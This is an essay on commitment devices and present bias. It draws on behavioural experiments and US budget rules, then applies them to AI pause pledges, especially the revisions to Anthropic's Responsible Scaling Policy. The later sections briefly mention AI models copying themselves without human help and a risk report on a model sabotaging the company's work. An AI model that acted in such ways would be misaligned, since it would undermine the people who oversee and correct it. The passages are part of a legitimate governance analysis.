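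A target could only lower a worker's pay for a given amount of work, but workers chose one 36 percent of the time. Kaur and colleagues estimate that those who set a target produced about 6 percent more as a result. The firm would have had to raise the rate of pay by about 18 percent to get the same increase.

The experiment also measured present bias through workers' output rather than their answers to questions. Workers received their pay weekly, and the researchers randomly assigned each worker a payday. Output was 8 percent higher on paydays than at the beginning of the pay week. Ordinary discounting can't plausibly explain this, because workers would have to discount the future by 4 percent a day. Workers whose output rose most on paydays were therefore probably the most present-biased.

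At first, these workers were no more likely than others to set targets, but after two months they were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so. Strongly biased workers who had set no targets in their first ten working days began to set them, while less biased workers who had often set targets at first became much less likely to. Kaur and colleagues call these detailed patterns suggestive, but the patterns are what we would expect if workers began with mistaken ideas about the contract and corrected them by using it.

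The workers' output still rose on paydays, so they had learned to manage their bias but had not overcome it. Being able to set a target raised the output of the more biased workers by about 9 percent and had no clear effect on the others.

The workers' choices confirm that uncertainty makes commitment less attractive. Workers set lower targets when they were assigned to computers that were especially vulnerable to slowdowns in the office network. On the more reliable computers, workers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to set a target if they chose the evening before than if they chose that morning. Sophisticated people should do this, since temptation is further away the evening before. On the vulnerable computers, workers were slightly less likely to set a target the evening before, probably because they wanted to see how fast the network was running first.

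### Drivers who paid to stay sober

Schilbach found that some people would give up a substantial amount of money for a commitment. He studied 229 male cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, most of whom had been drinking heavily for years. They took a breath test at an office every day for three weeks. One group could choose between a fixed payment and a payment that depended on the test, which was 120 rupees if they were sober and 60 if they were not.

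About half of these drivers preferred the sobriety payment to a fixed 120 rupees, although they could not earn more by choosing it. About a third preferred it even to a fixed 150 rupees, which meant giving up 30 rupees a day, or about 10 percent of their daily income, even if they were sober at every visit.

Several findings suggest that noisy judgement doesn't explain most of these choices, though it could explain some. The drivers chose three times over two weeks. Simple mistakes should have become less common as drivers saw what they were losing, but demand for the sobriety payment rose slightly. The drivers' forecasts of how often they would be sober were somewhat overconfident but fairly accurate on average.

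Schilbach also compared drivers who could choose their payment with drivers who had to accept the sobriety payment. The two groups were sober equally often, although about a third of the first group had chosen a fixed payment instead. This suggests that the sobriety payment most helped the drivers who chose it, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The gym members' choices showed no such pattern.

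Schilbach suggests demand was high because the drivers had long experience of their problem and knew how much it harmed them. They had also tried the sobriety payment for three days before choosing. At the end of the study, drivers who had received it throughout were about 14 percentage points more likely to prefer it to the fixed 150 rupees than drivers who had never received it. Some drivers may have wanted to please the researchers, although Schilbach notes that most other studies have the same weakness and still find little demand.

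The commitment achieved less than many drivers had hoped. The sobriety payment raised the share of drivers who arrived sober by about 13 percentage points, but drivers drank almost as much overall because they postponed their drinking until later in the day. A pause on training large AI models could fail similarly if developers complied but shifted their effort to other ways of making systems more capable.

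The gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study also had plenty of experience of their own behaviour, but they had never used the contracts before, whereas the workers and drivers had used theirs. People may therefore need experience of both the temptation and the commitment before they can judge whether they need the commitment.

### What people can learn from failure

Ali showed that experience doesn't always teach people their true β, even if they learn rationally, partly because they observe only the results of the choices they make. Someone who never keeps alcohol at home doesn't find out whether they could have resisted it, and someone who has never faced a large penalty doesn't find out whether it would have stopped them.

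*Learning About One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2022) tested how well people learn about themselves. Participants did a tedious task on two dates and predicted before each date how much work they would do. They were present-biased and at first naive about it, but after the first date they revised their predictions about as much as a rational learner would, even when the task changed. However, they had underestimated how much the first date would teach them. People who make that mistake see too little reason to try something to learn from it.

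This suggests that people can learn from a recent failure when asked for a new prediction soon afterwards. Everyday life may provide fewer such occasions. Carrera and colleagues showed gym members an accurate record of their attendance over the last 20 weeks. The members changed their forecasts only when the researchers also made them think about the record and told them that other people had been too optimistic. Sial and colleagues found that gym members also tended to forget the days they hadn't gone.

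People may also draw the wrong lesson from a failure, because a broken commitment could mean that the commitment was too weak, the goal was too ambitious, or they had bad luck. In Kaur and colleagues' study, less biased workers who missed a target became 12 percentage points less likely to set another, while the more biased workers carried on as before. Both reactions were reasonable, since targets helped only the more biased workers. But most of John's savers who defaulted turned down a second contract, even though a larger penalty might have helped some of them succeed.

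Even someone who correctly concludes that a penalty was too small doesn't know how large it should have been. In the earlier pause example, the planner sets an exit cost of 6 when 35 is needed. When the pause collapses, lawmakers learn that 6 was too little, but not whether 10 would have been enough. If they raise the exit cost a little each time, several pauses may fail before it is high enough, and each failure could do serious harm.

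A pause commitment that has never been broken may still be too easy to escape. If the condition that triggers it never arises, nobody has had to give anything up, so the commitment has not been tested. If a pause holds when stopping means giving up little, that is weak evidence that it would hold when stopping meant losing a large lead over competitors.

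## Whether lawmakers mispredict their own deferral

The gym members, savers and workers in these studies each decided for themselves, whereas a legislature decides by vote and its membership changes. Partial naivete can weaken a law the way it weakens a personal commitment only if the legislature makes present-biased choices and the lawmakers who write the law overestimate how closely later votes will follow it. Researchers have some evidence that groups make present-biased choices, but very little on whether lawmakers foresee that their legislature will.

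### How consistent people can form an inconsistent group

A group can reverse its plans even if none of its members would do so alone. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who always choose the option with the greater combined value. Neither is present-biased. Constantine multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience multiplies it by 0.8.

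Suppose they can have a benefit worth 10 to each of them today, or one worth 15 to each tomorrow. The first has a combined value of 10 + 10 = 20 and the second 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both benefits are a day further away, the smaller is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the larger 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But the next day, they face the original choice and take the 10.

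The couple's plans for distant days mostly follow Patience's wishes, because Constantine barely cares about those days. Together they value tomorrow at 0.65 of today, but they value the eleventh day from now at almost 0.80 of the tenth. As a day approaches, Constantine's impatience has more influence on their plans for it.

Jackson and Yariv prove that when members discount the future at different rates, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous agreement will be time-inconsistent, unless one member dictates the outcome.

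Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that a group can avoid the inconsistency if it doesn't recalculate the value of its options each day. If Constantine and Patience kept using the values they calculated at the start, they would still rate the later benefit at 13.35 and the earlier one at 13 when the time came to choose, and would wait as planned. A legislature that votes again each session probably does recalculate, since its current members don't have to use their predecessors' weights.

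A legislature could therefore behave as if its β were below 1 even if no member is weak-willed. But this gives no reason to expect naivete, because Constantine and Patience could do the same calculation in advance and predict exactly when they would change their minds.

### What groups do in experiments

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), participants acted as planners, choosing when other people with different discount rates would receive benefits. Three-quarters of the planners made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent. Each planner decided alone, so the experiment shows what happens when one person tries to balance conflicting preferences, not how a committee argues and votes.

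Experiments on joint decisions have produced conflicting results. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, asked 425 community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits between two dates a week apart. They made some decisions alone and some in randomly formed pairs. Individuals assigned about 9 percent fewer visits to the earlier date when they decided on that day than when they decided a week before, and pairs assigned about 13 percent fewer. The more present-biased member of each pair had more influence on the pair's bias.

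*Patience and time consistency in collective decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and L'Haridon, 2016) reports an experiment with the opposite result, in which individuals were impatient and inconsistent while groups were patient and highly consistent. Telling members how the others intended to vote helped groups settle on stable decisions. *Collective intertemporal decisions and heterogeneity in groups* (Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter, 2021) also found that groups of three were more patient than individuals, and traced this to groups in which at least one member had a lot to gain from waiting.

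The findings may disagree partly because Chaudhry and Hussain studied decisions about work, whereas much of the earlier research used money, for which people generally show less present bias. Chaudhry and Hussain also paired people at random, while some earlier studies used married couples, who may have chosen each other partly because they were alike. A legislature doesn't closely resemble either kind of group, because its members have rival supporters to satisfy and often make decisions whose burdens fall on other people.

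### What elected politicians choose

Experiments with real politicians avoid some of these differences. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel several decision tasks and compared their answers with ordinary citizens' answers. In one task, participants could fund a community centre with $10 million in six months or wait two years for a larger sum.

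On average, politicians needed about $14.3 million to wait and citizens needed about $14.6 million, according to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. These averages exclude the 30 percent of politicians and 50 percent of citizens whose answers were inconsistent. Reminding politicians of a coming election raised their average from $14.0 million to about $14.7 million, but the difference was not statistically significant.

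The politicians were clearly impatient, since they turned down large increases that came with an 18-month delay. But the task can't show whether they were present-biased, because both dates were in the future and β would reduce both amounts equally. A test of present bias would need to offer some politicians the $10 million immediately.

In another task, a government had invested $500 million in a loan programme that had returned less than promised, and officials wanted $100 million more. Eighty-four percent of politicians voted to continue, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Reluctance to abandon an investment could make lawmakers slow to halt an AI project even if they had no present bias.

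For *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada about a crumbling bridge. They could choose quick repairs that would last 10 years, or a new bridge that would take five years to build and last at least 60. Most chose the new bridge. When the researchers described the disruption during construction as more serious and the repairs as quicker, support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. A politician with no present bias could also have switched to repairs, because these changes made the new bridge a worse option.

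Politicians who thought voters focused on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focused on the long term. Politicians' support for it did not depend on how soon they faced an election. A lawmaker who abandons a pause may likewise be responding to what they think voters want, without being impatient themselves.

Most of these politicians said they would accept short-term costs for a long-term gain, but the choice was hypothetical and they gave up nothing by saying so. Neither study asked politicians to predict their later votes and then compared the predictions with the actual votes, as researchers have done with gym visits. Without that comparison, nobody can estimate a politician's β̂.

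### Judging others better than oneself

When lawmakers write a rule, they have to predict other people's choices as well as their own. *Asymmetric Naïveté* suggests they may be better at predicting other people's. Participants in that study expected a β of 0.87 from other people and 1.03 from themselves, when the true figure was 0.82.

In an earlier version of that paper, Fedyk also surveyed 57 accounting students at the University of San Francisco. They had until April 2, 2016 to email their instructor the name of a company they wanted to analyse. No two students could have the same company, so those who chose early had an advantage. On the first day of class, students predicted they would send the email 22 days before the deadline on average, but that their classmates would send it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days, and about a quarter of the students missed the deadline.

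Of the students who made both predictions, 58 percent expected to finish before their average classmate, and 12 percent expected to finish after. The survey was anonymous and offered no reward for accuracy, so some students may have reported what they hoped rather than what they expected, but they had no less reason to be hopeful about their classmates.

Fedyk's laboratory participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of immediate work than of future work. They predicted a drop of about 1.4 rounds for other people and almost none for themselves. By this measure, they foresaw less than half of other people's present bias.

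Cerrone et al. object that Fedyk's estimate of β̂, like Augenblick and Rabin's, treats effort and money alike. In their own experiment, participants did 14 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and had predicted they would do 10 percent fewer. People may therefore predict their own present bias better than Fedyk's estimate of 1.03 implies. This objection doesn't apply to the classroom result, because it only compares predicted dates with actual ones.

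In the earlier pause example, where lifting the pause brings a gain of 90 and a delayed harm of 100, a decision-maker with a β of 0.82 needs an exit cost of 8. Lawmakers who expected successors to have a β of 0.87 would set it at 3. If they expected to make the decision themselves, with a β̂ of 1.03, they would see no need for an exit cost. They would underestimate the problem in both cases, but more so if they expected to remain in office.

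Voting may reduce the effect of overconfidence. Each member of a 435-seat chamber has one vote, so a member who misjudges their own resolve but correctly judges everyone else's will predict the result quite well. Legislators could then predict their collective deferral better than an individual would predict their own. This argument fails if members are also overconfident about their whole party. Fedyk's participants judged strangers or classmates rather than allies, so those results don't rule this out.

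Researchers could look for this pattern by checking whether lawmakers write stricter rules for dates after they expect to leave office. But a government may also bind its successors because it disagrees with them, so the result would be hard to interpret.

### A payment rule that Congress kept overriding

The US Congress has adopted rules to restrain its own later spending and then set them aside. One of these rules limited what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. A 1997 law set a yearly target for spending on doctors' services, according to *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), a Congressional Research Service report. If spending exceeded the target, a formula reduced doctors' fees in later years until Medicare had recovered the excess.

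Spending stayed within the targets at first but exceeded them from 2002, when the formula cut fees by 4.8 percent. Congress let that cut take effect but never allowed another, and between 2003 and April 2014 it passed 17 laws to override the formula. The overrides lasted from one month to two years, and Congress passed five of the laws in 2010.

Each override made the rule harder to keep. The original formula could not change fees by more than 7 percent a year. But from 2006, the override laws required the government to calculate fees after an override expired as if it had never happened, so fees would drop all at once. Officials estimated that doctors' fees would fall by 27.4 percent in January 2012 and 26.5 percent in January 2013. In terms of the pause example, the immediate gain from escaping the rule kept growing, while escaping it still required only passing another law.

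Repeal was difficult because the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, has to assume that existing law will take effect. Its forecasts therefore included fee cuts that Congress had cancelled every year since 2003, and a permanent repeal seemed to add hundreds of billions of dollars to spending. In 2007, estimates for different replacements ranged from $177 billion to $331 billion over ten years. A short override looked much cheaper because the forecasts assumed the cut would happen as soon as the override expired.

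Congress finally repealed the formula in April 2015. The Senate voted 92 to 8 for repeal just before a 21 percent cut was due to take effect (American Medical Association, *Medicare payment formula bites the dust*). President Obama signed the bill two days later (Hahn and Blom, 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015*). The new law replaced the spending target with fixed fee changes (American Medical Association, *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*).

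Congress repeatedly used short overrides to put off a painful cut to doctors' fees. Procrastination could explain this, but so could a Congress that thought the formula was wrong and couldn't agree on a replacement. Fees may have needed to rise, and a formula written in 1997 could not reflect everything that happened afterwards. The Congressional Research Service gives the lack of an agreed alternative as one of the main reasons the formula survived so long.

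### A deficit rule with an easy exit

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 was a broader attempt at restraint. It covers new laws that change taxes or mandatory spending, which is spending on programmes such as Medicare that don't depend on a yearly budget decision. The White House budget office adds up these laws' effects on the deficit, averaged over five years and over ten. If, when Congress finishes its session, either total shows an increase for the coming year, the president must order automatic spending cuts within 14 days.

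No president has ordered the cuts, although Congress has passed many laws that increased the deficit. *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), also by the Congressional Research Service, tallies the ways lawmakers avoided the cuts between 2010 and 2025.

| Method of avoiding the cuts | Amount kept off or removed from the ten-year total | Share |
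|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in the 2010 act for continuing existing policies | $0.36 trillion | 2% |
| Declaring an emergency | $2.04 trillion | 12% |
| Clauses in new laws exempting their own costs | $7.83 trillion | 46% |
| Resetting the total to zero | $6.85 trillion | 40% |

Congress used an exemption or an emergency declaration in 82 laws and reset the totals in five. One of those resets, in 2018, erased a net saving.

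The American Rescue Plan of March 2021 was expected to add about $1.9 trillion to the deficit over ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress postponed the resulting spending cuts from 2022 to 2023, then to 2025, and cancelled them in December 2024. Naive procrastinators would act this way, but so would lawmakers who never meant to make the cuts and didn't want to say so.

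The main obstacle to escaping the commitment is the need for 60 votes in the Senate. The party in power can pass some budget bills with a simple majority, but *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* notes that an exemption clause might break the rules for such bills. In 2025, lawmakers instead put the reset in a bill to fund the government. The Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* quotes Romina Boccia, a budget analyst at the Cato Institute, as saying they did this to get the 60 votes. Senators who wanted to fund the government had to accept the reset too.

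The threatened cuts may have been too large to be believable. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, the laws of 2025 would have required $529 billion in cuts in the first year, but the government could have made at most $200 billion. The act limits the Medicare cut to 4 percent and protects many other programmes. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) calculated that the remaining programmes did not have enough money to cover the rest. A severe penalty can therefore be a weak commitment if everyone expects lawmakers to cancel it.

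The totals may understate the rule's effect because they count only bills that became law. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* argues that the rule has stopped many deficit-increasing bills from being considered at all. The Medicare formula and pay-as-you-go are also well known because Congress kept setting them aside, so they can't show how often legislatures break their own rules in general.

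### Over-optimistic budget forecasts

Governments record some predictions about their own future restraint in budget forecasts. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments predicted faster growth and healthier budgets than they achieved. The errors were larger for forecasts three years ahead than for shorter ones, and larger during booms.

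This optimism can have the same effect as a β̂ that is too high, because a government that expects a boom to continue sees no need to save. But a budget forecast combines predictions about the economy and the government's own behaviour, so a finance ministry could be realistic about its willpower and still overestimate tax revenue.

Some of the optimism may also have been deliberate. Frankel found that the bias was worse in eurozone countries, whose governments had promised to limit their deficits. A government that forecasts strong growth can appear to meet the limit without raising taxes or cutting spending. Chile let panels of independent experts make the key economic assumptions, and its official forecasts were not overoptimistic. This fits Fedyk's finding that people judge others more accurately than themselves, but it would also happen if outside experts had less reason to mislead.

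### Four explanations for a weak rule

A legislature might adopt a rule that is too easy to escape for at least four reasons. Its members may have overestimated their future resolve, or they may have wanted the credit for a strict rule without the burden. They may have settled for the strongest rule their opponents would accept. Or they may have wanted to be free to change course for good reasons. The table shows the evidence we would expect under each explanation.

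| Explanation | Private forecasts when the rule was adopted | Reaction when the rule fails | The next rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivete | Supporters expect to comply | Surprise | Stronger or abandoned if they learn, equally weak if they don't |
| Weakness for show | Supporters doubt they will comply, but express confidence in public | No surprise, and often a prepared way out | No stronger unless the public notices |
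| Bargaining compromise | Some supporters warn that the rule is too weak | Disappointment, but little surprise | Stronger if the supporters gain votes |
| Justified flexibility | Supporters name the circumstances in which they would lift it | No surprise if those circumstances arise | About as strong, with clearer exceptions |

Private forecasts are the most useful evidence because only naive lawmakers would sincerely expect to comply and then fail to without good reason. They are also the hardest evidence to obtain, since lawmakers have little reason to write down that they expect their own law to fail. Official cost estimates are no substitute because estimators assume compliance whatever anyone believes.

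Naivete may explain why Congress passed the Medicare formula. Congress accepted the first cut, which suggests that at least some members had meant the rule seriously. Naivete explains the later overrides less easily. When Congress wrote the pay-as-you-go act in 2010, it included a temporary exception for laws that would continue to override the formula, so lawmakers evidently expected more overrides.

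The Senate's 92 to 8 vote for repeal in 2015 suggests that few senators still thought the target was a good idea, which fits justified flexibility better than naivete. But the repeal doesn't settle what went wrong, because naive lawmakers who had learned from experience might also have given up on the target, much as most of John's defaulting savers turned down a second contract.

Pay-as-you-go looks more like a compromise or a rule made partly for show. Congress passed it as part of a law that raised the limit on government borrowing, which suggests a bargain between members who wanted to borrow and members who wanted restraint. The rule also had exceptions from the start. Emergencies, the clearest case of justified flexibility, account for only 12 percent of the amount that escaped the rule, and most of that came from the pandemic year of 2020. Congress has repeatedly reset the rule but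 hasn't strengthened it. Some members who voted for it may still have believed it would hold, but the public record doesn't show how many.

The forecasts Frankel studied are closer to direct evidence of naivete because governments recorded them in advance and they were too optimistic. But the forecasts were public, and the larger errors in the eurozone are what we would expect from governments that wanted to appear to be keeping a promise.

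## What AI pause pledges and safety rules show so far

AI developers have published promises about what they will do if their systems become dangerous, and some have explained why they later changed them. These documents contain some of the forecasts and reactions missing from the record of Congress's budget rules.

A developer or government can get out of a promise to pause in at least five ways. It can rewrite the promise, decide that the condition for pausing has not arisen, claim an exemption because competitors are going ahead, postpone the date when the promise takes effect, or break it if there is no penalty. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, because it made an explicit promise to pause in 2023 and has published each revision since. Developers that promised or explained less are harder to assess and may be no more reliable.

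### Rewriting the promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. The first version, which took effect in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Models at the time were at level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic would then need tighter security, and would have to test the model more strictly before releasing it.

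As part of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required safety measures in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The company could also change the policy. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic's 'responsible scaling' policy introduces outline for safe AI development*, changes needed approval from Anthropic's board, which first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to balance the interests of the public and shareholders. Much the same rule applied in 2026. The trust cannot veto a change, and the company can publish one on the day it takes effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share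 filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees support them.

Anthropic revised the policy eight times in less than three years. The table lists the changes most relevant to a pause, taken mainly from the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main change relevant to a pause |
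|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safety measures fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise, but replaces fixed tests with broader assessments |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors |
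| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and says Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again |

The first major revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the original public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that commitment. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

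In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models had come out.

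Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but found that they were prioritising competitiveness and economic growth. It feared that it could not provide the safeguards needed at the policy's higher levels on its own. A report from the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

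Anthropic had serious reasons for dropping its promise to pause until the necessary safeguards were in place. If one company can't put those safeguards in place alone, keeping the promise could mean stopping indefinitely while others continue. But a promise to pause matters only when safeguards fall behind, and Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected them to fall behind.

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. The revisions have made it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing, even though they have reduced what it has promised to do.

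### Judging one's own trigger

A pause commitment takes effect only when someone decides that its condition has been met. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make this decision. They judge whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and whether development should go ahead, then report their decision to the board and the trust.

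The first version of Anthropic's safety policy left less to judgement in at least one area. A model would reach ASL-3 if it completed half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the policy so that this result would lead to further investigation instead of automatically triggering ASL-3, because it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 protection. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, saying they might miss new dangers or be too cautious.

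This discretion became more important as models improved. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

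Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced a different threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it specified that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they merely kept progress from slowing down. The company acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define.

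A developer could avoid a pause indefinitely by redefining its trigger in this way, but Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026, in which the company based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged, though without certainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

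*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

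Anthropic's declaration is evidence that a company will sometimes admit it has crossed a threshold. But the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Under the policy, crossing this threshold leads mainly to security research, closer monitoring of AI development, more testing and outside review. A company may be less willing to admit crossing a threshold if doing so would halt its work.

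An honest company may also notice a major acceleration too late. Zinner reports that Anthropic first warned investors that it might not recognise one until after it had happened, then added a week later that this had already occurred.

### An exemption if competitors go ahead

In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. It wrote that the risks of other companies' models would not make the same risks acceptable in its own. The company wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer could justify a dangerous model by pointing to someone else's.

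By 2026, Anthropic's main concern was the harm a careful company might do by stopping alone. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

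The company therefore made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. The table summarises these promises as of version 3.4, where a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
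| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

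The promises don't cover the case in the last row, where the pressure to continue would probably be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

Conditional promises make sense in a prisoner's dilemma. They can also encourage competitors to improve, since a competitor that proves its system is safe brings Anthropic's promise closer to taking effect. But Anthropic has to judge its competitors' progress and safety, often with little information. The policy requires "clear" or "strong" evidence before the main promises apply, so uncertainty leaves Anthropic free to continue.

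The one substantial check is that both the board and the trust must approve Anthropic's risk report if the company decides to go ahead largely because competitors' systems already pose similar risks. The trust has less power over changes to the policy itself, because the board only has to consult it. Since a commitment is only as strong as its easiest exit, the trust's veto would not stop a determined management that could persuade the board to rewrite the rule.

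### Postponing the difficult part

A company can also keep a commitment in place while postponing the difficult part. In 2023, Anthropic specified its ASL-3 safeguards in some detail but left the ASL-4 safeguards for later. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped this promise, saying that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels and that the approach would be needlessly complex. It activated ASL-3 safeguards two months later.

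Anthropic had a good reason to wait to define the higher safety levels, since nobody in 2023 could know exactly what safeguards a much more advanced system would need. But the delay meant that the company never had to work to a detailed ASL-4 standard. The higher levels were still largely undefined when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

Governments can postpone rules more directly. The European Union's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the date to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Its main reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply.

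These requirements would not pause AI development, but they show why it is hard to tell from a single postponement whether a legislature is procrastinating or delaying sensibly. Enforcing a rule before anyone knows how to comply with it could do more harm than waiting. But a legislature that procrastinated would also find good reasons for each extension, as Congress did when it kept overriding Medicare's payment formula.

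### Promises without penalties

Anthropic has attached no fine or other formal penalty to its policy, which it calls voluntary. It describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". If it breaks them, it mainly risks its reputation with employees, customers and regulators. It has taken some steps to increase that risk, including protecting staff who report breaches and having outsiders check about once a year whether it has followed its procedures.

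It isn't clear how much the company lost by dropping its promise to pause. Nine months later, it went public in a debut that *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls record-breaking. Investors may still have valued the company less because it dropped the promise, or they may have welcomed the change.

Smaller breaches also had mild consequences. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of model evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that neither lapse had created much risk, and then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also meant a similar delay would no longer break the rules.

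Recent promises made with governments are voluntary too. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?*, a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Amodei sees the accord as support for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Neither deadline had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to know whether the companies would meet them. Auditors could make broken promises easier to detect, but hiring them does not commit a company to stop training if the auditors find a danger.

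The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is even looser. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promises require so little that a signatory would find it hard to break them.

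### Why a company might wait 14 days and ask the law for 60

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can understand them. Developers would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much more capable new model to improve future models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A government agency could then increase the wait substantially.

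Anthropic adopted a similar wait, but for only 14 days. During that time, staff will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they can still use it for safety and security work, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei has said the wait may become longer.

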